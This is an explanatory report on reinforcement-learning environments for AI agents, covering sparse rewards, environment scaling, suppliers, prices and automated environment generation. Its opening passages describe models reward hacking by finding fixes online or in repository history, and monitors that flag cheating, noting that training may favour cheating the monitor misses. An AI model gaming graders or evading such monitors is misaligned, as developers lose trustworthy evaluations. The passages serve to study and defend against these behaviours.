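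Exploits in real environments are often mundane. A model may search the web for the solution or look in the repository's history for a later version that contains the fix. Du and colleagues block these routes by restricting network access with a program the agent can't alter and hiding the history until grading, when some tests need it. They also package everything the tests need with the task, so a change on an outside server can't affect the score. One founder told Barber and Denain that a new environment needs "many many iterations" of checking for reward hacking.

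Developers can also add a monitor that checks how the agent reached its result. *hacktrace* (2026) describes both a monitor trained to flag attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeed, and a set of 173,561 labelled coding rollouts. Failed attempts matter because a model that tries to cheat and fails may succeed after more training.

The penalty changes what the model learns. Suppose a group contains one honest success, one exploit that passes and six honest failures. If the grader misses the exploit, the honest success and the exploit both get +1.73. If it scores the exploit 0, the exploit gets −0.38, the same as an honest failure. If it scores the exploit −1, the honest success gets +2, the exploit −2 and the failures 0, so training specifically discourages cheating. But the monitor then becomes part of the grader, and training may favour whatever kinds of cheating the monitor fails to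 detect.

### One score for a long task

Even a perfect grader gives little guidance when it scores only the final result. Suppose an agent takes 100 good steps in one attempt, makes one mistake and fails. GRPO gives every token the same negative advantage, so the good steps become less likely along with the mistake. Good steps turn up more often in successes, so this wrong penalty on good steps averages out, but only over many attempts. Longer tasks generally need more attempts, and each attempt takes more compute.

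Scoring intermediate steps helps an agent learn. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a single final score with rewards that included at least three checkable results along the way. Adding the intermediate scores helped as much as making 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts per task. The extra scores also give the model more opportunities to cheat, since it may learn to collect the intermediate rewards without finishing the task.

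Time is a separate limit. Rohin Shah, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that RL attempts last "a week at most" for now. A developer who waited for week-long attempts to finish before each update could update the weights only 52 times a year. Many systems, including LEGO-RL, start new attempts without waiting for others to finish, but some attempts then come from an outdated version of the model.

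The philosopher Toby Ord tried to quantify how inefficient sparse feedback is in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He measures information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Specifying one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. For most of pretraining, however, the model can already partly predict the next token, so seeing it provides only about 3 bits.

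In RL, a pass-or-fail score gives at most 1 bit of information per attempt. If an attempt contains 10,000 tokens, which Ord considers typical of early reasoning models, that is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guesses a million tokens per attempt, which makes it 3 million times less. Overall, he estimates that the shift to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

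An attempt graded pass or fail provides at most 1 bit of information on average, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 2% pass rate, the average is 0.14 bits, because failure is almost certain and so carries little information. A success at that rate carries 5.6 bits, but the developer has to pay for about 50 attempts to get one.

These figures measure the amount of information, not its usefulness. Ord acknowledges that information about whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of the web's information is detail such as the exact wording of a hasty comment. He also notes that the figures are upper limits, since a model may not absorb everything available, and that partial credit could raise the limit for RL.

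Pretraining also gives a model many abilities before RL begins, so RL can be effective with very little information when it only has to make an existing ability reliable. A model that solves a task in 2% of attempts can already produce a successful approach, and singling out a one-in-50 possibility takes only log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits. This argument is weaker for skills the model doesn't have at all, because there is no successful attempt to reinforce.

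RL also discards much of the information in a rollout. An error message may contain hundreds of bits, but the usual algorithms don't train the model to predict it. *SPADE* (2026) describes an alternative, tested in eight environments, in which agents try different actions and learn from what happens next, without any reward. If such methods work at scale, a model could learn far more from a long attempt than it does from the final score.

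Ord attributes RL's evident success to its narrowness. He argues that RL can make a model very good at the tasks developers choose, but that the model will gain fewer unplanned abilities than it did from pretraining. METR's finding that agents do worse when people judge the whole result is consistent with this prediction, but could also have other explanations. A more direct test is whether training in one set of environments improves a model's performance in others.

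### More environments and more varied ones

Zeng and colleagues ran this test on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. They trained each model on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, kept the rest of the set-up unchanged, and tested it on 50 other environments. Every increase in the number of training environments improved the results. A single environment could already generate unlimited problems, so the gain came from variety, not the amount of data.

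They then trained a 1.5-billion-weight model that had stopped improving on its original 136,000 problems. About 1,100 hours on a high-end chip, using all 400 environments, raised its average score on six maths, coding and logic benchmarks by 3.37 points. Spending 3,600 hours on the old problems instead raised it by 0.49 points. Training on puzzles therefore improved results on other kinds of test, contrary to the strongest version of Ord's worry. The comparison mostly shows the value of fresh environments, because the model had already learned most of what it could from the old data.

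He and colleagues separated the effects of environments, tasks and repeated attempts for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. They defined loss as L = −log(success rate) and fitted

L = K D^(−α) + L∞,

where D is the quantity of one input and L∞ is the loss that would remain however much of that input they added. For the 8-billion-weight model on maths and code, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts per task. Doubling the number of environments thus removed 25% of the avoidable loss, doubling tasks removed 16% and doubling attempts removed 7%. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and type of task that they tried.

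The way developers create new training environments makes a large difference to how well an agent handles unseen repositories. They can change the tools or the format of the test results in one repository, or they can add another repository. He et al. compared training on 64 variants of one repository with training on eight variants each of eight repositories, using the same amount of compute. The success rate on unseen repositories was 18.0% with one training repository and 26.1% with eight. Changing only the starting state had little effect.

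Environments and tasks were also complements. When there were few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement. At the largest budget tested, dividing the budget according to the fitted formula gave a 14-billion-weight model a 51.3% success rate, compared with 42.9% from putting nearly all of it into repeated attempts.

The benefit of each added environment shrinks as the total grows. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that increasing the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978 raised the average score on four tests of tool use from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, citing a larger gain from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85. This is weak evidence because the first step added 25 environments and the second added only 10.

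The surrounding software needs to vary too. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 30 billion weights on the same office-style tasks, using either one scaffold (which they call a harness) or 18. The 18 scaffolds differed in their instructions, tool names, presentation of results, handling of old context and working procedure. They tested the models with unfamiliar scaffolds, including Anthropic's Claude Code. With GRPO, the average score rose from 29.8 to 39.0% for the smaller model and from 37.3 to 42.8% for the larger one.

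This improvement would not have shown up in a test that used only the original scaffold. With that scaffold, the larger model scored 59.8% on one benchmark after training with a single scaffold and 59.6% after training with 18. With unfamiliar scaffolds, it scored 48.1% after training with one and 58.6% after training with 18. Some of what the model learned from training with a single scaffold was therefore specific to that scaffold.

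### When adding environments makes a model worse

In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 environments in which an agent has to interpret images, such as grids and game boards. They found that training on a well-chosen 30 worked better than training on all 200 with the same total compute. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-weight model in environments it had not trained in. The first score is the success rate, and the second is the average return, a normalised measure of reward.

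| Training | Single-step tasks | Multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 environments | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 chosen at random across categories | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 chosen by ability | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| The same 30, with gradual difficulty | 22.1 | 16.8 |

To choose the 30 environments, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 list the abilities each environment requires, then repeatedly added the one that brought the most new abilities, with penalties for overlap and conflict. Two environments conflict if the weight changes that help in one would hurt in the other. Without the conflict penalty, the average improvement over the untrained model fell from 40% to 3%. In the version with gradual difficulty, the agent at first received hints, including text descriptions of the images, which the environment removed as the agent improved.

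Conflict between environments seems to be worse with images than with text. With text descriptions in place of images, a model trained on all the environments together scored 69.5, close to the average of 70.4 for separate models trained on one environment each. With images, the joint model scored 43.2 and the separate models 48.4.

Bai and colleagues found something similar with scaffolds. Training on all 243 combinations of scaffold variations gave worse results than training on the selected 18, even though the 243 included the scaffolds used in the test.

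Both experiments kept total compute fixed, so each environment or scaffold received less training as the number grew. Zhu et al. acknowledge that some of their environments may not have received enough training. A frontier developer with far more compute could train longer on all of them, and a larger model might have more room for skills that conflict in a small one. The best number of environments at the frontier could therefore be much higher than these results imply. The largest budget in He et al. was about 8 × 10^19 operations, and they claim only that the order of their exponents is reliable, not the values.

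Experiments with small models also don't show which environments would still be useful to a frontier model, which would probably pass many of these tasks every time and learn nothing from them. Small models may also make graders look safer than they are. An exploit that an 8-billion-weight model never discovers does no harm in an experiment, but IBM Research's results suggest that a more capable model would be more likely to find it.

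## Who builds training environments, what they cost and how far AI can build them

The small models in those experiments trained mostly on puzzles, games and simple tools. Before a frontier developer can train an agent on office work, someone has to build a simulated office. This requires software engineers, people who know the job, and a lot of checking.

### From a job to a set of tasks

Builders first choose which job to simulate. According to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on training-data companies by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, OpenAI and Anthropic work through fields such as finance, law and cybersecurity roughly in order of economic value. One of the report's examples is an assistant whose boss wants to see someone in Shanghai next week and gives no other details.

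Engineers then build working copies of the programs the job involves, here a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system. The copies have to respond to whatever the agent does, return to their starting state before each attempt, and keep data from simultaneous attempts separate. Responding to any action is the hardest part, and many suppliers avoid it. They deliver a fixed sequence of steps that a person has already taken, so the software may not respond when an agent tries something else.

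The copies also need realistic contents, because the agent has to work out from old messages whom the boss means. Some suppliers buy the records of failed companies. Humanlaya, a Chinese supplier, looks for bankrupt firms that had about 100 staff at their peak. These firms' emails, chats and business records show how a real company operated.

Experts then write the tasks and graders. A program can check that an email went to the right person, but not that the itinerary is sensible. For that, experts write a rubric, a list of conditions that a person or a model scores one by one. Some tasks have 40 or 50 conditions, and a few have more than 100. Before delivery, a careful supplier has another expert solve the task without seeing the answer and testers look for exploits.

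Coding tasks are easier to produce because public repositories contain millions of records of real work. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 repositories. After initial filtering, a language model wrote installation instructions for each remaining change. The pipeline then ran the tests before and after each change, and kept the change only if it fixed at least one failing test and broke none. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original changes.

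A related method, SWE-smith, gets more tasks out of each repository by planting bugs in working code and keeping those that make a test fail. Kourabi and Patel think frontier developers probably combine the two methods. They also believe companies are buying defunct start-ups just for their private repositories.

### Who does the work

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 start-ups selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Companies that used to sell human labels, such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, have entered the market too. One founder told Barber and Denain that these companies' main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than a developer could hire. Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, reports that Mercor added engineering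 capacity in July by buying the environment start-up Deeptune. In the same week, the environment builder Bespoke Labs announced $40 million of funding. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, lists insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its backers.

AI developers also build environments themselves, which saves them the supplier's profit margin and keeps their training priorities secret. They also know some subjects, such as AI research, better than any contractor. Software companies are natural partners because they know how their products behave in unusual cases, but some resist. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site, and Google has made it harder for outsiders to collect the material they would need to imitate Gmail. Google has an advantage in building its own environments because it already owns Docs, Sheets and Maps and doesn't need to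 copy them.

The people who write tasks have changed as models have improved. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president at Mercor, told 虎嗅网 that early labelling work meant jobs like marking stop signs in photographs, which any diligent person could do. Mercor later recruited people with doctorates and maths olympiad medallists to write solutions and scoring criteria. Now even an excellent Python programmer may not be enough, because Mercor wants to see how that person connects a customer database to a company's other tools. Suppliers base their prices largely on what such experts normally earn and how long the work takes. They constantly need new experts, because a customer that has bought tasks on one branch of law will want a different branch next.

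Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people, published in January 2026, give the most detailed picture of what limits production. Nine of the 18 answered in writing. Several interviewees said the hardest part is keeping quality up as the number of tasks grows. One founder said finding experts "isn't that hard" but managing them and checking their work is. Contractors may let a language model write the tasks they are paid to write themselves, and few people are good at supervising the process. Sellers have a reason to emphasise quality, because it justifies their prices, but a researcher on the buying side made the same complaint.

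By November, finding experts seems to have become harder too. Mahapatra said that building a network of them was now difficult, though TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* puts Mercor's network at over five million people. Both can be true if many lawyers are available but few can turn their judgement into a reliable rubric.

Buyers have also become more careful. 虎嗅网 reports that developers now train models with and without a purchased dataset to see whether it was worth the money, and blacklist suppliers whose data are poor. Even well-known tasks can be faulty. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bugs mentioned earlier, and a check of 138 of its problems found substantial faults in 59.4%.

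### Prices and total spending

Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees who discussed prices put a single task at $200 to $2,000. In rare cases, a very complex software task costs $20,000. A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, a figure Barber and Denain take from Kourabi and Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis. One interviewee had heard of prices around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex application such as Slack. Two founders independently said that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights.

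Writing the tasks can therefore cost far more than copying the software. A copied website may support hundreds of tasks, and 300 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $300,000, or 15 times the price of the copy. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. Even 500 would cost only $10 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models.

Most prices from later in 2026 are for products other than environments, such as recordings of a user's actions. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for such a recording, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for one that includes the whole working process. These recordings cost about as much as tasks did in January.

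Estimates of total spending vary widely. In the most quoted figure, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic actually spends tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, likely to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Starting from $50 million, that would be $150 to $250 million. The estimate covers only two kinds of environment, and Wing VC has a stake in the market as an investor in Bespoke Labs. Still, Anthropic discussed spending far more than suppliers appeared to be receiving.

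Mercor's accounts show how quickly the wider market is growing. 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026) relays The Information's report that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from developers of foundation models, and Mercor paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. In November, Foody's *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) announced a funding round that valued Mercor at $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms. Neither the Mercor nor the Chinese figure separates environments from ratings, demonstrations and evaluations.

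### What a billion dollars buys

Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, 2025) that $1 billion would be a reasonable environment budget for a large developer. OpenAI spent perhaps $30 billion in 2025, 5% of which is $1.5 billion. The table shows how many environments $1 billion buys at three prices, assuming one task per environment. The last column adds the cost of the compute to train on all of them, at $2,400 each, a figure from the environment company Mechanize.

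| Price per environment | Number bought | Expert time for each, at $100 an hour | Compute to train on them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 million | 1 hour | $24 billion |
| $1,000 | 1 million | 10 hours | $2.4 billion |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | 100 hours | $240 million |

Each row of the table represents 10 million hours of work, or about 5,000 people working full time for a year. Engineers can reduce the hours by making similar environments in batches. But a developer could not use the 10 million cheap environments, because the compute would cost too much. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026, which is less than the compute cost in the first row. For comparison, DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

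The figure of $2,400 comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assume 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens:

64 × 0.5 million × $15 per million = $480 per training run.

If the developer uses each task in five runs, the total is $2,400 per task. Greenblatt estimates $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. The difference comes from the price of an attempt, which Erdil and colleagues put at $7.50. Their total of 320 attempts, 64 in each of five runs, is within Greenblatt's range.

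Mechanize's cost estimate is probably too high for the time it was written. It used the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4, on the grounds that a developer could have sold the same compute at that price. A developer with spare chips gives up less, because the price includes a profit margin. The 500,000 tokens were also a forecast for the following year. With the 100,000 tokens Mechanize was seeing in 2025, the same calculation gives $480 per task over five runs. Mechanize also benefits if developers believe that cheap tasks are wasteful, because it sells carefully made ones.

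How much a developer should pay for a task depends heavily on how much it spends on compute to train on that task. Suppose one supplier charges $200 per task and half of its tasks are sound, while another charges $1,000 and 90% are sound. If training on each task costs $2,400, a sound task costs (200 + 2,400)/0.5 = $5,200 from the cheaper supplier and (1,000 + 2,400)/0.9 = $3,778 from the more expensive one. If training costs only $100, a sound task costs $600 from the cheaper supplier and $1,222 from the other. The two suppliers cost the same per sound task when compute is $800 per task, which is near the top of Greenblatt's range and far below Mechanize's figure.

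A developer can limit the waste by dropping tasks that the model never solves in the first run. Tasks with faulty graders are harder to filter out, because a task that rewards an exploit produces a mix of passes and failures, just as a good task does.

Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task and move away from automatically generated tasks. Five months later, the usual price was still $200 to $2,000 per task. Researchers have also become much better at generating environments automatically.

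### How a model writes an environment

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, built an open pipeline that needs almost no human input. They gave a language model the names of 100 popular websites and had it invent scenarios, such as an online shop or a travel service. A filter removed near-duplicates and scenarios in which users only look things up, which left 1,000. For each of these, the model took the following steps:

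1. It wrote ten tasks that a user might want to complete.
2. It designed a database with the tables those tasks require, and filled it with sample records so that every task was possible from the start.
3. It listed the tools an agent would need, then wrote the code for them. An average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.
4. It wrote a checking program for each task, which compares the database before and after the agent's attempt.

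The pipeline ran each component after generating it. If the code crashed, the model received the error message and tried again, up to five times. With GPT-5 generating the components, this cost $57 per 100 samples, so an environment with ten tasks cost less than a dollar. At the January prices, a person would charge at least $2,000 for ten tasks.

Wang and colleagues trained models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights on 526 of the environments. The 8-billion-weight model improved from 53.8 to 65.9% on a test of calling software tools correctly, from 26.4 to 33.5% on simulated customer service, and from 6.7 to 11.2% on a set of real online tools. None of these tests came from the training environments. Training on a rival set of 191 generated environments raised the customer-service score more, to 39.4%, but lowered the tool-calling score from 53.8 to 36.8%.

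Most of the improvement came on easy tasks. In the tool-calling test, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on tasks that need few calls, 15.3 on those that need a moderate number and only 1.1 on those that need the most. This model was also much weaker than GPT-5, which wrote the environments and helped grade the attempts. A company training the world's best model has no stronger model for those jobs.

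Two AI reviewers examined 100 of the environments, and one found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. About 44% of the bugs came from unusual inputs that the code did not handle, and 11.5 to 14% of tasks were impossible to complete. These faults made a checking program a poor grader on its own. The 8-billion-weight model reached 60.0% on the tool-calling test when only the program graded its attempts, and 55.5% when only a language model did. Its score of 65.9% came from using both, with the language model reading the program's findings before giving a verdict. Language-model judges are not fully consistent, and about 9% of GPT-5.1's verdicts flipped when it judged the same 100 attempts five times each.

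Instead of writing code, some developers have a language model simulate the environment by generating the response to each action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defends this approach for environments such as search engines, which are impractical to program. But errors build up. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which language models predicted the next state of simple text worlds with about 99% accuracy. At that accuracy, a simulation would have about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake if errors were independent. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the simulator, with the same tasks and tools, the 8-billion-weight model's tool-calling score fell slightly, to 52.5%.

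### A model that designs its own training

In *SPADE* (Self-Play in Adaptive Synthetic Executable Environments), a single model writes new environments throughout training and learns to solve them, without needing a stronger teacher.

Acting as designer, the model reads a document from a large collection of texts and writes a small environment as a program. It also writes a hint that helps with the task but does not reveal the answer. Acting as agent, it attempts the task 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. The designer's reward depends on the difference:

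r = (average score with the hint) − (average score without it).

The value of r is close to zero if the agent succeeds both with and without the hint, because the task is too easy, or if it fails both times, because the task is too hard or broken. A high r means that the agent could solve the task but doesn't yet know how. In one generated puzzle, the average score rose from 0 without the hint to 1 with it. The full reward also gives the designer credit for tasks that the agent wins 40 to 60% of the time. Training then updates the same weights for both the designer and the agent.

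The researchers tested a model with 30 billion weights on eight maths, science, coding and reasoning benchmarks that it had not trained on. The table shows the average score for each training method.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| The 400 hand-built environments of Zeng and colleagues | 53.0 |
| A fixed set written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Full self-designed training | 58.3 |
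| Self-designed, without the source documents | 53.5 |
| Self-designed, without a memory of past environments | 53.2 |
| Self-designed, without memory or training of the designer | 40.5 |

Adapting environments to the agent seems to matter more than having a stronger model write them, though the GPT-5.5 set also lacked the memory. The last row shows that a model can get worse by training on its own badly written environments. The gains were uneven, reaching 18 points on one set of generated maths puzzles but only about 1 point on competition maths, where the model already scored well.

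The source documents kept the environments varied. Every 100 environments contained the equivalent of 68 distinct ones with the documents and only 4 without them. At one stage, the model without documents wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. Even the full system produced many poor environments. By the end of training, only about a third of its environments had an agent win rate between 20% and 80%.

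These results come from short games and simulated tools. The comparison did not include the expert-written tasks that frontier developers buy. The designer also cannot write anything more complex than the model can express.

### How much of the work AI does at the frontier

Outsiders can't easily tell what share of the leading developers' environments is made by AI, because the developers disclose numbers of environments but not that share. Wang and colleagues note that DeepSeek used a synthesis pipeline to create thousands of environments for V3.2. *Agent-World* used an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to find environments and to write the tasks and much of the grading material. 虎嗅网 reports that a developer that buys 100,000 items may expand them to 300,000 by creating variations, which would then make up two thirds of the total.

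TrustList reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries, which suggests that even a company selling human expertise uses AI heavily. But the salary figure probably excludes the contractors who write the tasks and receive most of Mercor's revenue, so the ratio doesn't show that AI costs more than experts. In January, Kourabi and Patel said that people still wrote most rubrics.

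In 2025, Greenblatt doubted that AI would soon build high-quality environments with little help. Human engineers take perhaps a few days to build a new class of such environments, so Greenblatt guessed that an AI would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours. Before then, AI can still save much of the labour by helping people build ordinary environments, as pipelines in 2026 already do for simple software.

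### From building to checking and choosing

Automation has made writing an environment so cheap that checking it can become the main expense. Wang and colleagues' 10,000 tasks cost less than $1,000 to generate. Having an expert check each one for an hour, at $100 an hour, would cost $1 million. AI reviewers are much cheaper, but they may miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the task, and two reviewers can agree on a wrong verdict.

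Li and colleagues, whose survey compared GRPO with PPO, found that researchers have established ways to test whether an environment works correctly, but much less developed methods for measuring whether a collection of environments is varied, difficult enough and faithful to the real job. For example, a generated online shop can work correctly and still teach an agent little about how a real shop handles an angry customer or a missing delivery.

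Choosing what to simulate is also hard to automate. SPADE depended on human documents for variety, and its researchers chose the broad skills the designer should cover. When they reduced these from six to two, the average score fell from 58.3 to 53.7. SPADE's tool-use version gained most on the benchmark that most resembled the generated environments. Automation therefore helps most where people have already identified a useful kind of task and can easily tell success from failure.

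This probably makes ordinary coding and office software much weaker constraints than they were in January. It helps less with work where experts disagree about what a good result is or have never written down how they decide. As 虎嗅网 points out, a company's old records show what its employees did but rarely why, so suppliers still have to find people who can explain the reasons.

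## Skills that cannot be practised in a simulator

For some skills, nobody can build a good training environment at any price, so a model would have to learn them some other way. A supplier can copy a company's mailbox and calendar, but not its customers and competitors, or the years that pass before anyone knows whether a decision was right.

### What a task needs before a model can practise it

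Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave three conditions for this kind of training in a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes. The environment has to be resettable, so the model can start again; efficient, so the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning an automated process can score any attempt.

| Task | Can it be reset? | Are many attempts cheap? | Can a program score it? |
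|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | Yes, by restoring the repository | Yes, on identical copies | Yes, by running the tests |
| Buy something on a live shopping site | No, the order is real | No, the site blocks the agents | Yes, by checking the order |
| Run a business | No | No, each takes years and real money | Only after years, and luck affects the result |

GRPO can't learn from a single attempt at running a business, because it compares each attempt's reward with the group average. With only one attempt, the two are equal and the advantage is always zero. PPO can learn from a single attempt, but only if its value network already predicts fairly well how such businesses turn out.

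Suppose a developer instead gave 64 copies of an agent $100 million each to found a rocket company. This would cost $6.4 billion and take perhaps a decade. If each company had a 2% chance of success, there would be a 27% chance that they all failed and the model learned nothing. The companies would also compete for the same engineers and customers, so each agent's result would depend partly on what the others did.

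### Why computer use lagged behind coding

Computer use means operating software as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Dwarkesh Patel asked in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) why computer use had improved more slowly than coding. A program can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item or submitted a tax return, so scoring isn't the obstacle.

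Patel, the podcast host who interviewed Schulman and Millidge, thought the missing requirement was what he calls grindability, the ability to run many attempts in parallel on a simulator that behaves the same way every time. A thousand agents can work on identical copies of a repository, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through the same checkout. Developers can train agents on cloned websites instead, though Patel considered these too laborious to build at scale. He expected rapid progress once AI could write accurate clones.

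He also mentions two other explanations. Models see much less good visual material than text in pretraining, and video fills the context window quickly, at about a million tokens an hour. If poor vision were the main problem, most of the agents' mistakes should be misreading screens and clicking in the wrong place, while if context were the main problem, they should do worst on long tasks, where they have more to keep track of.

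Results published since then give some support to each explanation. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) tested agents on 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim using an old company portal, a mailbox and a bank account, and a new email changes the task partway through. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of the tasks, although it had scored 83.5% on an earlier benchmark of much shorter tasks. Agents forgot stated constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped final checks, but they rarely failed because of clicking. These failures suggest a problem with context more than vision, but they could also come from too little practice at long tasks.

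Full completion is a strict standard because each task has about 27 checkpoints. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each checkpoint would pass all 27 only a quarter of the time. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%.

By September, scores were considerably higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* also reports 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. The software company Powerdrill lists Astra's result as a partial score on the benchmark's offline tasks. The most comparable earlier figure is therefore 54.8%, not 20.6%, though it comes from a different selection of tasks.

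Clicking was still a problem for some models. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to see where agents went wrong, and found that click mistakes were among the common failures. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test.

On short office tasks, the best agents now make hardly any mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (8 December 2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots, and three models scored 98%. Most of the points the leading models lost came from two tasks that involve following a drawn line. In the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined closely, misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points.

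Patel's example is now out of date, much as he predicted, but his explanation for the earlier delay could still be right. Clones became much cheaper to build during 2026, and computer use improved over the same months. But OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to work on pretraining and alignment as well as RL, so we can't tell from its scores how much practice on cloned software contributed. A developer could measure that contribution by training two copies of a model, one with the clones and one without.

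Agents can also avoid the screen. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher, at a half to a third of the cost, when Artificial Analysis gave them code tools in place of the browser. This matters for forecasts of when AI could do a remote office worker's job. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, expected such a system in about one year if the work has good programming interfaces and in about two if it depends on a browser, according to *我们距离RSI还有多远*, 张's account of Patel's September discussion with three AI researchers.

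### Whether practice carries over to the real world

No one can replicate an election or a rocket company in a simulator, however good AI becomes at copying software. According to Patel, AI developers are betting that they won't have to, because a model that has practised millions of tasks in thousands of environments will learn how to approach any unfamiliar problem by making a plan, noticing mistakes and trying something else. It could then learn a particular business while working in it. Patel estimates that during training, models learn about a millionth as much as a person would from the same amount of experience. The developers think this matters little, because training happens once and its cost is spread over billions of user sessions.

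There is some evidence of this kind of transfer. Toner wrote in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that reasoning models seem to have learned from maths and code to go back after a mistake and to split a problem into parts. Both habits are useful in almost any work. In the September discussion, Millidge said that researchers already see RL generalise in practice. Schulman said that many of the most important advances have been kinds of generalisation that nobody had reason to expect, such as models improving on hard-to-check tasks after training on easy-to-check ones. But he also said it is hard to predict when this will happen, so past surprises are weak grounds for expecting more.

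Others who have trained these models are more doubtful. Ashvin Nair, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI before joining the coding company Cursor, argued that RL does not generalise beyond the tasks it trains on, according to a summary in Web Directions' *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*. O'Neill compared AI progress to Moore's law, the long, steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which depended on a series of separate inventions. If AI needs another invention as important as RL, models trained in today's environments may not be able to find it.

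Patel supports his doubt with a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when users give it long ones. Patel asks how skills would carry over from office tasks to building a company if they don't carry over from short tasks to long ones. This is a lot to infer from a comment about context length, as Patel partly admits. O'Neill, despite his other doubts, thinks skill at shorter tasks does help with longer ones.

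Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student Javed defend the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. On this view, whatever a model learns in advance is an approximation that it has to keep correcting as it works. They consider training on synthetic data "a big mistake". They founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually, so they have a commercial interest in this view.

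The hypothesis is hard to deny, but it doesn't settle the dispute. People also start new jobs with an incomplete understanding of the work and correct it as they go. A model could do the same within one long session if it learned well enough from what it read. The two sides disagree about how much a model can learn without changing its weights, and how long it can keep learning that way.

The transfer experiments by Zeng and colleagues and by He and colleagues don't cover the disputed cases, because a program could reset and score every environment they tested on. To test the developers' bet, someone would have to keep a whole type of work out of training, have experts judge the model's attempts at it, and see whether the results improve as the number of other training environments grows.

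*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee. The test covered only one workplace, and it doesn't show whether the models lacked general skill or only knowledge of how Epoch AI does things.

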